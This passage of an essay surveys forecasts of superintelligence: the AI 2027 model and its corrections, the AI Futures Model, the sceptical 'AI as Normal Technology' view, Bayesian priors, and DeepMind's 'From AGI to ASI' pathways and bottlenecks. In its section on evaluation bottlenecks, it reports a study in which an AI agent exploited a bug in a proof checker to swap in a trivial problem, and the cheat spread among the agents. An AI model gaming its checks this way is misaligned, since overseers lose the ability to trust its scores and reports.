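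Titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points. They matched the data about equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other gave one of a few months. Of six defensible curves, some predicted a superhuman coder in mid-2026, others in the 2030s, and one never. The data alone are not enough to show which curve is right, so the predicted date depends largely on which curve the forecaster chooses.

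### The reply and the first corrections

Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked titotal and paid a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes. They dropped the argument about release delays and agreed that the graph did not represent their model. Lifland treated the 10 percent as uncertain in his revised version.

They defended the model as a whole, arguing that a forecaster has to include factors that matter even if nobody has data on them, and that a flawed model others can inspect is better than none. They still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility. In the revised models, the median arrival dates were 2029 and 2030, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 was 25 to 40 percent. In Lifland's model, that chance was still above 10 percent without the disputed curve.

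Other readers disagreed in similar ways. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal demanded too close a match with past data in several places. *The practical value of flawed models* agrees with titotal about the curve, and its author had already set the probability of accelerating growth to roughly zero when trying out the code.

Titotal was right about the curve, and the group's later changes support this. Kokotajlo and Lifland first replied that the criticisms would not move their overall median much, but later edited the reply to say that a significant change was plausible. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. The critique doesn't address the takeoff supplement, which has no data series comparable to METR's and depends even more on guesses.

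### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced both supplements with the AI Futures Model. With Lifland's settings, the median for a superhuman coder moved to 2032, from 2027 or 2028 in the original models. The AI Futures Project breaks down a five-year change in one of those models as follows:

- about two years because AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding;
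- about one year from new estimates of the inputs;
- about one year from slower projected growth in computing power and staff;
- about one year from counting the computing power that experiments need.

Part of the first item was a bug. The old model also omitted diminishing returns to software research, and its makers hadn't noticed. The group says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. This is a reason for caution about all such forecasts, because the intervals around the old dates covered uncertainty about the inputs but not errors in the model.

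Takeoff is also slower in the new model. In the old model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The new one estimates how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments from how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures. With median inputs, that improvement alone no longer makes each doubling shorter than the last. The model still gives a 38 percent chance that the step from superhuman coder to ASI is as fast as the old median of about a year.

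Lifland's adjustments for what the model leaves out raised the chance of a takeoff under a year only slightly, and mostly made one of one to three years more likely:

| Time from automated coder to ASI | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years, or never | 57% | 40% |

The last row combines a four-year takeoff with one that stalls. In some simulated runs, the intelligence explosion fizzles out, and the company needs more computing power before it can reach ASI. A government would want to know how much of the 40 percent is delay and how much is failure, but the table doesn't separate the two.

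Kokotajlo trusted the model's takeoff forecasts less than its dates and drew his own takeoff distribution by eye. He expected little new evidence about takeoff in the following year and thought disputes about how to model it mattered more than better estimates of the inputs.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The group has published enough of its past forecasts to show how stable they are. The table gives its median forecasts for AGI, which it defines here as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

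| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid 2029 | About mid 2033 |

The April figures follow from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which Kokotajlo and Lifland each brought their median date for AGI about a year and a half closer. Lifland's median for the automated coder went from early 2032 to mid 2030. Time horizons had been doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

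Lifland's figure for that requirement was 125 years. In a comment published by the AI Futures Project, he calculated how much his differences with Kokotajlo affect the forecast. Using his figure in Kokotajlo's settings, after a small change to the doubling time, moved the predicted arrival of the automated coder from October 2028 to December 2029. For takeoff, the most important input by far is how quickly AI improves at choosing experiments, which Kokotajlo set at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. Changing only that input to Lifland's value lengthened Kokotajlo's predicted takeoff, the time from automated coder to ASI, from 1 year to 1.75 years.

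In August 2026 the group added two more ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on the revenue of AI companies. Both gave nearly the same date as the method based on time horizons, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is only modest evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project admits that they may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing. The agreement is also about when the automated coder will arrive, so it is almost no evidence about what comes after it.

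The August update slowed takeoff again by accounting for the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms. Earlier versions had assumed that these algorithms take effect at once. This delay is the generation time that, in Ord's analysis, limits how fast growth can become. Brendan Halstead, a new forecaster in the group, suspected there were more such delays, so he added a 25 percent probability that a six-month minimum applies to the takeoff from automated coder to expert-level AI.

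Halstead gave the automated coder a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. With his settings, the model had produced estimates of 70 and nearly 90 percent, which he found too confident.

The group also decided in August that its forecasts would assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. Some members had already been assuming this, although the documentation implied that their forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. The earlier medians are therefore not strictly comparable with the new ones or with each other.

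A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* commented that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for expert-level AI had not converged, even though Kokotajlo's was now less than two and a half years away. One of the forecasters agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". The two share a model, an office and most of their evidence, so the gap of about four years between their medians is a fair indication of how much each date depends on judgement.

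### AI 2040 is a recommendation

In July 2026 the group published a second scenario, in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Alexander calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

The plan is a verified agreement to ban runaway intelligence explosions. As *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises it, the two countries spend a cautious decade making AI safe and spreading its power widely. Even so, the economy roughly doubles every year during this period, and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid 2030s.

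The 2040 date is therefore not a revision of the forecast, and comparing the two titles doesn't show how far the group has retreated. But the plan does treat governments as able to delay the step from expert-level AI to superintelligence for years, even when the technology would allow it. Someone who thinks such an agreement has a real chance should give a lower probability to superintelligence within three years of AGI than the AI Futures Model does.

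### Easier to test

A dated scenario can be checked against events. In April 2026 the group judged that the world was moving about 65 percent as fast as the scenario, and in August it put the figure at 70 to 90 percent. The chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", described the period well. The next chapter matched events poorly, because China had not merged its AI companies into a national project and the leading American companies were not as secure as OpenBrain. The public also paid less attention to AI than predicted, on the group's chosen measure.

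These results deserve some credit, but they are mostly about the first two steps of the chain. Kokotajlo and colleagues had described the story up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because it mainly extended existing trends. Someone who expected a shortage of chips to hold back automated research could also have predicted the rise of coding agents in 2026, so getting that prediction right does little to favor an intelligence explosion over that view.

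Measuring the pace can also make the scenario look more reliable than it is. If the world moves at 75 percent of the scenario's speed, the automated coder arrives in mid 2027, but the rest may not follow with a similar delay. The later chapters depend on a feedback loop. If that loop is too weak, the acceleration fades, and superintelligence may not arrive on any stretched version of the timetable.

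The takeoff supplement includes numerical predictions that could turn out to be wrong. For example, it predicts that a company with a superhuman coder will improve its algorithms about five times as fast as it would without AI. If such a coder arrives and the speed-up is only twofold, the scenario's account of the following months will need revising. Outsiders would need access to the company's records to measure the speed-up.

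Publishing the details has also made errors easier to find. Titotal could find the faults in the curve because the group had released its code and assumptions, whereas critics could not have checked a vague statement that AGI might come soon in the same way.

### And easier to believe

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within weeks, and US Vice President JD Vance later read the scenario. Titotal suspected that people took it so seriously because it combined a gripping story with technical-looking graphs, and knew of people who had based life decisions on it. A commenter who had worked on the scenario replied in the discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that the team had tried hard to make it convincing only if its claims were true.

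The website stated the uncertainty, but its headline dates came from a path that was improbable by the group's own estimates. The revised models of mid-2025 put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at 25 to 40 percent, and the median estimate for the length of takeoff was about a year. On those figures, the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027 was probably no more than 10 or 15 percent. The full scenario must be less likely than that, because it also requires specific thefts, political decisions and a particular order of events.

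Readers are likely to miss this, because such a causal story invites the conjunction fallacy. The title made the problem worse by naming a year that was neither Kokotajlo's nor Lifland's median when the scenario came out. The scenario's concreteness helped critics test the forecast, but it also made the forecast more persuasive than its probability warranted.

A reader can get most of the scenario's benefit by using the story to understand how the steps might connect and taking the probabilities from the forecasters' distributions. For the last step, that means starting from Lifland's 60 percent probability of ASI within three years of an automated coder, rather than from the story's nine months.

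## "AI as normal technology": the case against making superintelligence the baseline

Two weeks after AI 2027 appeared, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known case for a different baseline, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They call a similar path for AI the median outcome, which suggests a credence below one-half in superintelligence over the same period, but they give no probabilities.

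Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" technology, but they don't consider it minor or finished. They expect it to become far more advanced than it was in 2025 and to keep improving. They decline to predict what comes after that, because a useful prediction may be as impossible now as predicting computers was at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

### From a method to its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that people often lump together as AI progress. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns methods into products. *Diffusion* spreads the products through society, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the three with a language model (invention), a code editor built on it (innovation), and individuals using the editor to make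 simple apps (diffusion).

Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round of practice on real roads safe. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

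Most of this argument is against a claim that goes beyond the five steps of the chain, that superintelligence would transform the world soon after it arrived. A company could build a superintelligence while hospitals and law firms still worked much as before. The argument applies to the fifth step only if AI has to learn some abilities from slow experience in the real world. An AI that needed years of trials on patients or economies to master medicine or policy could not become superhuman at virtually everything just by improving its own algorithms.

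Narayanan and Kapoor argue more briefly against the third and fourth steps. AI researchers tend to cluster around popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. A study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas break through less often in fields that publish more papers. More research, even by AI, may therefore produce less progress than its volume suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually, without a single moment when recursive self-improvement begins.

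*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, adds that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI. It offers much more evidence about deploying than about building. It concedes in a footnote that the whole normal-technology thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

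The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Such figures depend heavily on what counts as use.

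The group's better reply is that an intelligence explosion needs very little diffusion. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI, and adopt their own latest models quickly, so slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, would not hold them back. The group also points out that gradual growth can still be fast, because growth can accelerate without sudden jumps. Narayanan and Kapoor's diffusion argument is therefore a good reason to expect a delay between superintelligence and its wider effects, but only weak evidence that AI companies won't reach superintelligence.

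### How much room there is above humans

The fifth step assumes that AI can far exceed human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could pass humans and keep going. They also think AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than those people.

The AI Futures Project answers by citing a parody in which Garfinkel and colleagues "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human because size has no single definition. It is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet plainly is. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but both were smarter than a tree shrew. This is a fair answer to the worry about measurement, though it doesn't show that AI will surpass humans by such a wide margin.

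Comparing AI with people who use AI also makes superintelligence hard to achieve by definition, because people can adopt any new system. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a person paired with a chess program can do little better than play whatever it recommends. If the same became true of research or strategy, the human team would match the AI only by following its recommendations. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the human experts in their comparison to 2010 technology.

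Narayanan and Kapoor's more substantial objection is that many tasks, such as predicting a fair coin toss, have an *irreducible error* that no amount of intelligence can remove. They think trained humans are already near the limit at forecasting events such as elections and at persuading people to act against their own interests, so they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at either.

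The AI Futures Project agrees that limits exist but sees no reason to place them at the human level. It argues that someone looking for the limit of forecasting would have chosen professional pundits in 1980, "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records) in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a fixed biological limit. They say better polls and tools will improve human forecasts too, and they think fairly simple tools are enough to extract nearly all the available information.

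"AI as Normal Technology" may well be right that AI won't beat people at forecasting elections. But an AI with that limit that was far better than people at science and engineering would still fit most of what people fear or hope for from superintelligence. Being unable to far exceed humans at a few tasks rules out ASI only if "virtually all" domains is read very strictly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from *power*, the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better knowledge and tools. A capable AI likewise needs access to money, machines or institutions before it can do much, and people can withhold that access. This argument is about whether superintelligence would lead to a loss of control, so it doesn't lower the probability of any step in the chain.

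### Policy without probabilities

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments applies to every step. They say that a sound probability needs either many similar past cases or an exact model, like the one that gives the odds in poker, and that AI risk has neither. Forecasters can make their questions precise by choosing narrow milestones, but then the answers may not mean much. For example, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 95 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, on a question that defined parity by exam results.

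"AI as Normal Technology" recommends that governments aim for resilience, the capacity to limit harm whatever its source, through measures such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Some of its proposals would be risky if its argument is wrong. For example, releasing powerful models openly reduces the concentration of power but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

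The AI Futures Project objects that the essay treats nuclear war as a risk that analysts can reasonably quantify, although those estimates are also disputed. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranges from 16 to 40 percent. The group also recalls the start of the Covid pandemic, when some people extrapolated the growth in cases and others trusted that the world rarely changes quickly. The extrapolators were right about Covid, though the group admits that other scares proved unfounded.

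Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to distrust a figure like 60 percent when it comes mostly from judgement. But a government that refuses to estimate the probability of a danger still has to decide how much to spend on it, and whatever it spends will make more sense at some probabilities than at others. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim to describe the median outcome is also a rough probability judgement.

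The journalist Derek Thompson accepted in 2026 that the economy so far looked as Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted, but thought the dangers of AI might justify extraordinary government action. They replied that May in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, and granted that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow diffusion therefore offers little protection against misuse, and their case on misuse depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. They still preferred resilience to restrictions, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium that would make restrictions easy to enforce.

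### Williams's concession

The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to such sceptics but concedes more than they do. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective" with three claims: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards.

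Williams gives the superintelligence perspective a low *prior* (his credence before looking at the specific evidence) because it predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years, and such transformations are rare. But he knows of no decisive argument against it. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that its supporters are wrong about speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than they expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the social effects more gradual, but AI would still be heading in the direction they describe.

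Narayanan and Kapoor fit this description fairly well, since they expect capabilities to keep increasing but reject the usual concept of superintelligence. The computer scientist Cal Newport does not. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) says that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that language models are many innovations away from them. He is right that nobody knows how to build them, but this is weak evidence against a forecast in which AI helps to find the missing innovations. Newport dismisses that idea as a trope from the 1960s, but its age doesn't affect whether AI can now do the research.

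Someone persuaded by Williams would reject AI 2027 as a baseline but still have reason to prepare for much of what it describes.

### The same evidence and two priors

Bayes' rule says how evidence should change a prior. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose one person gives the superintelligence perspective a credence of 2 percent and another gives it 30 percent. They then see evidence that both consider five times as probable if the perspective is true as if it is false. The first person's odds rise from 2/98 to 10/98, a credence of about 9 percent. The second person's rise from 30/70 to 150/70, or about 68 percent.

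| Evidence seen | Prior of 2% | Prior of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 30% |
| One piece that multiplies the odds by 5 | 9% | 68% |
| Two independent pieces | 34% | 91% |
| Three independent pieces | 72% | 98% |

Neither person has made a mistake, but the evidence has widened the gap between them from 28 to 59 percentage points. Only further independent evidence will close it. Three benchmark records that reflect the same trend do not multiply the odds by 5 three times.

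People also disagree about the factor by which new evidence should multiply the odds. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change a reader's opinion of their thesis, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. This implies a factor of about 1, which is reasonable for the claim about social effects. It is harder to defend for the earlier steps of the chain, because breakthroughs should be more common if AI is about to automate research than if it is not.

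### Where a prior comes from

A prior usually comes from a *reference class*, a set of past cases that seem similar. Narayanan and Kapoor use past general-purpose technologies and openly assume that AI is similar enough to them. None of those technologies transformed the world within a few years, but there are too few of them to justify a very low prior on their own. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, estimates the chance of a first success after *n* failures as 1/(*n* + 2). With 20 past technologies, the estimate would be about 4.5 percent, and it would take 48 to bring it down to 2 percent.

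This class is also a better guide to diffusion than to automated research, since electricity did not do the work of electrical engineers. Computers have long helped engineers design better computers without setting off an intelligence explosion, which supports the sceptics, but people still did most of the thinking. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that AI's effects could be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

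Failed predictions about AI are another possible reference class. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference hoped that ten people could make significant progress toward human-level AI in two months. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams predicted that the pace of technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. These failures are a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but a weaker reason to think the event will never happen, because something can still arrive after many premature predictions.

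Sceptics have also made poor forecasts. Theodore Modis, who fits levelling-off curves to technological trends, expected internet use to stabilise at around 72 percent, but in the United States it has passed 90. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and it did. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario did well on the technology, but he has conceded that it mostly got the direction of social effects wrong. That mixed result fits the distinction between inventing a technology and diffusing it.

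The third candidate is the long-run history of growth. The world economy took many centuries to double when most people farmed and now doubles in a few decades, so another acceleration would continue an old pattern. But this is a single history with only a few accelerations, and earlier ones took generations. Growth can also slow down. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

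A forecaster can average across classes. If she thinks the 2 percent and 30 percent priors are equally well founded, her prior should be 16 percent, and the evidence that multiplies the odds by 5 raises it to 49 percent. So even a sceptic who gives half the weight to the less favourable classes can end up close to an even chance, if she accepts that the evidence is that strong.

### How much risk of error people accept

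Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreements like these are largely philosophical. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They further divide each camp by its members' tolerance for *epistemic risk*, roughly how much risk of being wrong people accept when they make a claim.

| | Claim | Examples |
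|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalists | The transformation is inevitable | Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil |
| Weak transformationalists | It is likely, if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible | Nick Bostrom |
| Weak skeptics | Long-range prediction is possible, but growth will level off or follow another pattern | Theodore Modis |
| Strong skeptics | Long-range predictions are not meaningful, or not worth prioritising | Margaret Boden, Daron Acemoglu |

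Strong transformationalists accept the most epistemic risk and strong skeptics the least. People in the weak groups can argue about a growth curve and perhaps change each other's probabilities, but a strong skeptic may refuse to give a probability. The economist Acemoglu limited his forecast of AI's effects to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor share much of the strong skeptics' distrust of probabilities, though they do make specific predictions.

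Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof, because they have to show that machine intelligence is feasible, that the past is a good guide to the long-run future, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This is a strong objection to anyone who calls superintelligence inevitable, but a weaker one to someone who gives it a 20 percent chance, which may be enough reason for a government to start preparing.

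### The predictions in late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's economic predictions have held up best. In 2026, Thompson found that employment and wages were still rising in jobs that had seemed vulnerable, such as radiology. He quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI could not yet do any job that existed in 2022 from end to end. This evidence fits slow diffusion, but it would also fit the months before an intelligence explosion inside an AI company.

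The predictions about capabilities in "AI as Normal Technology" have done less well. The paper predicted that AI would go far beyond human performance in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. In 2026, AI systems found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Computers can check a proof and quickly test a suspected vulnerability, so these successes are weaker evidence about tasks where feedback is slow or ambiguous. "Relatively few" is also too vague to refute outright.

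The essay described a gap between what AI agents can do and what they do reliably. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the company for withholding the code and for calling a prompt of many thousands of lines a single prompt. But they accepted that evidence is mounting that agents can work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Such agents narrow the gap, but they are not a reliable assistant for everything.

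Forecasting and persuasion are harder to score. AI would have to beat trained teams equipped with simple tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor are unsure how far to allow for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A test of persuasion would have to involve a real sacrifice. They don't think persuading people to give a £20 bonus to charity is enough, because people often give to charity anyway.

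The prediction that matters most for the chain is about recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought in September 2025 the AI community was nowhere close to. Williams cites a METR assessment that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably caused most of the current acceleration. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that automation will increase gradually, and a doubled pace is still slower than making three years of progress in one year. But it is evidence that the second and third steps have begun, and by their own footnote it should make them less confident in the rest of their thesis.

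## Google DeepMind's "From AGI to ASI": pathways and bottlenecks without probabilities

Researchers at Google DeepMind share Narayanan and Kapoor's reluctance to state probabilities, but they take superintelligence much more seriously. Genewein and thirteen colleagues, including Shane Legg and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, published *From AGI to ASI* in June 2026 and revised it in November. They describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence and seven bottlenecks that could slow or block them. They treat the importance of each bottleneck as an open research question and give no odds for superintelligence or any of the pathways.

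### The four pathways

Developers can pursue all four pathways at once, and progress on one may help the others.

*Scaling* means using more computing power, more data and larger models. It is the only pathway with enough past data to fit a forecast, and it might lead to superintelligence even if individual models stopped improving. Suppose that developers can run 1,000 copies of the first AGI, and that effective compute then grows tenfold a year. After five years they could run 100 million copies, or a million copies at a hundred times the speed. Genewein and colleagues think it would be hard to deny that millions of much faster copies would amount to superintelligence, even if each copy were only as intelligent as a person.

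*Paradigm shifts* would replace today's basic method of training a large neural network to predict human-made data and then fine-tuning it. The replacement might be a completely new architecture or a different kind of hardware. Genewein and colleagues call it "near impossible" to predict such shifts and their effects, which makes this the hardest pathway to forecast.

*Collectives* of many AGIs might achieve more than any single AGI, just as companies and research institutes achieve more than any one person. An AGI chief executive could talk to every employee and would need fewer layers of management. But human groups also benefit from members with different skills, and nobody knows how much of this benefit a group of near-identical copies would get.

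*Recursive improvement* takes three forms in the report. First, AI can write better code and design better chips. Second, it can produce better training data, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. Third, groups of AIs can divide up their work and reinvest the resources this saves. Weak versions are already under way, but Genewein and colleagues see no precedent for forecasting a strong one. It could accelerate explosively, stall quickly, or do anything in between. AI 2027 and the Forethought simulation both depend mainly on this pathway.

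"From AGI to ASI" also argues on theoretical grounds that there is room above the human level. Legg and Hutter measure intelligence by an agent's average performance on all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Hutter's hypothetical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it, and they improve with more computing power. This partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about a single scale of intelligence, although two systems with the same score can be good at very different things. The argument doesn't show how much computing power it would take to reach higher scores, and the simplest approximations need enormous increases for small gains.

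### Tenfold growth for ten years

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three trends. Each year, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, investment in chips grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 to be conservative. At that rate, effective compute would be ten billion times as large after ten years.

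The ten-year figure is extremely sensitive to the three inputs:

| Assumption | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The three estimates, unrounded | 11.25 times | 32 billion times |
| Rounded down to 10 | 10 times | 10 billion times |
| Each factor 10 percent lower | 8.2 times | 1.4 billion times |
| Each factor 20 percent lower | 5.8 times | 40 million times |
| Investment stops growing | 4.5 times | 3.4 million times |
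| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 22.5 times | 33 trillion times |

Rounding alone cuts the total by more than two-thirds. If each factor is 10 percent lower, the total falls to about one twenty-fourth of its original value. The last row uses a higher estimate of algorithmic progress that Genewein and colleagues also cite.

The threefold figure for algorithms is rough. "From AGI to ASI" bases it partly on image recognition, where the computing power needed for a given result fell "at about twice the rate of Moore's law". If Moore's law means 1.5-fold growth a year, twice that rate is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25-fold, which lowers the ten-year total to about 1.8 billion. The paper reports similar and perhaps faster progress for language models, so the threefold figure may still be right for those.

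Investment is the least likely of the three trends to last for ten years. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, it would become about 9,500 times as large. Annual spending on chips that started at $100 billion would reach some $950 trillion, several times what the whole world now produces in a year. Unless AI makes the economy grow explosively, investment growth has to slow down. Genewein and colleagues think better algorithms might make up for this. If investment stayed flat, algorithms would have to improve nearly sevenfold a year to keep effective compute growing tenfold a year.

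The extrapolation is more useful over short periods. Even if each factor is 10 percent lower, the 1,000 copies of the first AGI grow to 37 million after five years instead of 100 million, which hardly affects the argument about scaling.

Growth in effective compute also doesn't translate directly into more ability. Genewein and colleagues say that new capabilities might grow in proportion to effective compute, or that compute might have to grow exponentially for capabilities to increase at a steady rate. In the second case, a ten-billion-fold increase in effective compute would produce ten equal gains in capability, each about as large as one recent year's progress.

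### Seven bottlenecks and what might overcome them

Genewein and colleagues listed six bottlenecks in June and seven in the revised version, and they name a counterforce for each. The last column of the table shows which pathways each bottleneck would affect, based on their discussion where it is explicit and on inference elsewhere.

| Bottleneck | What could go wrong | Counterforce | Pathways affected |
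|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training data runs out | Simulations, self-generated data, methods that need less data | Mainly scaling, and self-improvement through data |
| Economics and resources | Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Revenue from AI, better efficiency, new infrastructure | All four |
| Limits of the neural paradigm | Large pretrained networks can't reach AGI | Research on extensions and replacements, with help from AI | Mainly scaling |
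| Research gets harder | Each advance takes more effort | AI that picks better experiments and costs less to run | Mainly paradigm shifts and recursive improvement |
| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Collectives, faster computing, learning from interaction | Mainly scaling and recursive improvement |
| Evaluation | Nobody can test general ability above the human level fast enough | Tests made by AI, AI help for human judges | All four |
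| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or a public backlash lead to limits | Economic pressure and international competition | All four |

The limits of the neural paradigm mostly concern the first step of the chain, reaching AGI. If developers have built AGI from a large pretrained network, such networks were evidently good enough to reach it. Someone estimating the probability of superintelligence given AGI should therefore give this bottleneck less weight, though the networks could still level off soon afterwards.

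Genewein and colleagues think that research getting harder may slow progress only slightly. A company could match the 18-fold growth in researchers that sustained Moore's law within hours by running more AI researchers on chips taken from other work, or within weeks by installing new chips. They acknowledge that the AI researchers would still have to run experiments. A shortage of chips for those experiments would bring back the second bottleneck, so the two bottlenecks are not independent.

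Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's co-authors, suspects that today's AI can recombine the concepts in its training data but cannot discover fundamentally new ones. This hypothesis is called the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity. If AI has to test new concepts in the physical world, the speed of those experiments may limit its progress.

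"From AGI to ASI" suggests that a large collective of AIs could become superintelligent even if none of its members could invent basic new concepts. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own definition, which requires an ASI to outperform whole research fields. Some fields succeed by inventing new concepts, and more copies of an AI that can't do this would not obviously help. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols with physical reality, but "From AGI to ASI" leaves open whether current models have this limit.

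There is better evidence for the evaluation problem. Genewein and colleagues describe a study by Davide Paglieri and others in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. If a company let an AI improve itself against a faulty test, the AI's scores could keep rising without the AI getting better.

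### Bottlenecks that block every route

Three of the seven bottlenecks can affect all four pathways. Scaling, collectives and recursive improvement all need chips, energy and money, and developers may have to spend heavily on building a new kind of AI before they can tell whether it works. Every pathway also requires some way to check that a system has improved. A government that limited AI research in general would slow all four, though a limit on computing power alone would do less to stop a new method that needs little of it.

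Having several pathways therefore supports the case for superintelligence less than it seems to, because the probability that at least one succeeds can't exceed the probability that no shared bottleneck blocks them all. But Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to look harder for new paradigms if scaling reaches a limit, so failure on one pathway could make success on another more likely, at least if the cause of the failure doesn't affect both. A shortage of text would probably redirect money toward other methods, while a financial crash would leave less money for all of them.

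Genewein and colleagues set aside one further obstacle by assuming that researchers will solve AI safety and alignment well enough, though they warn that this is not "a light assumption". They note that companies cannot make good use of an unsafe or uncontrollable AI for automated research. A reader who doubts the assumption should therefore lower her credence in superintelligence, or at least expect it later.

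### Why a median may say little

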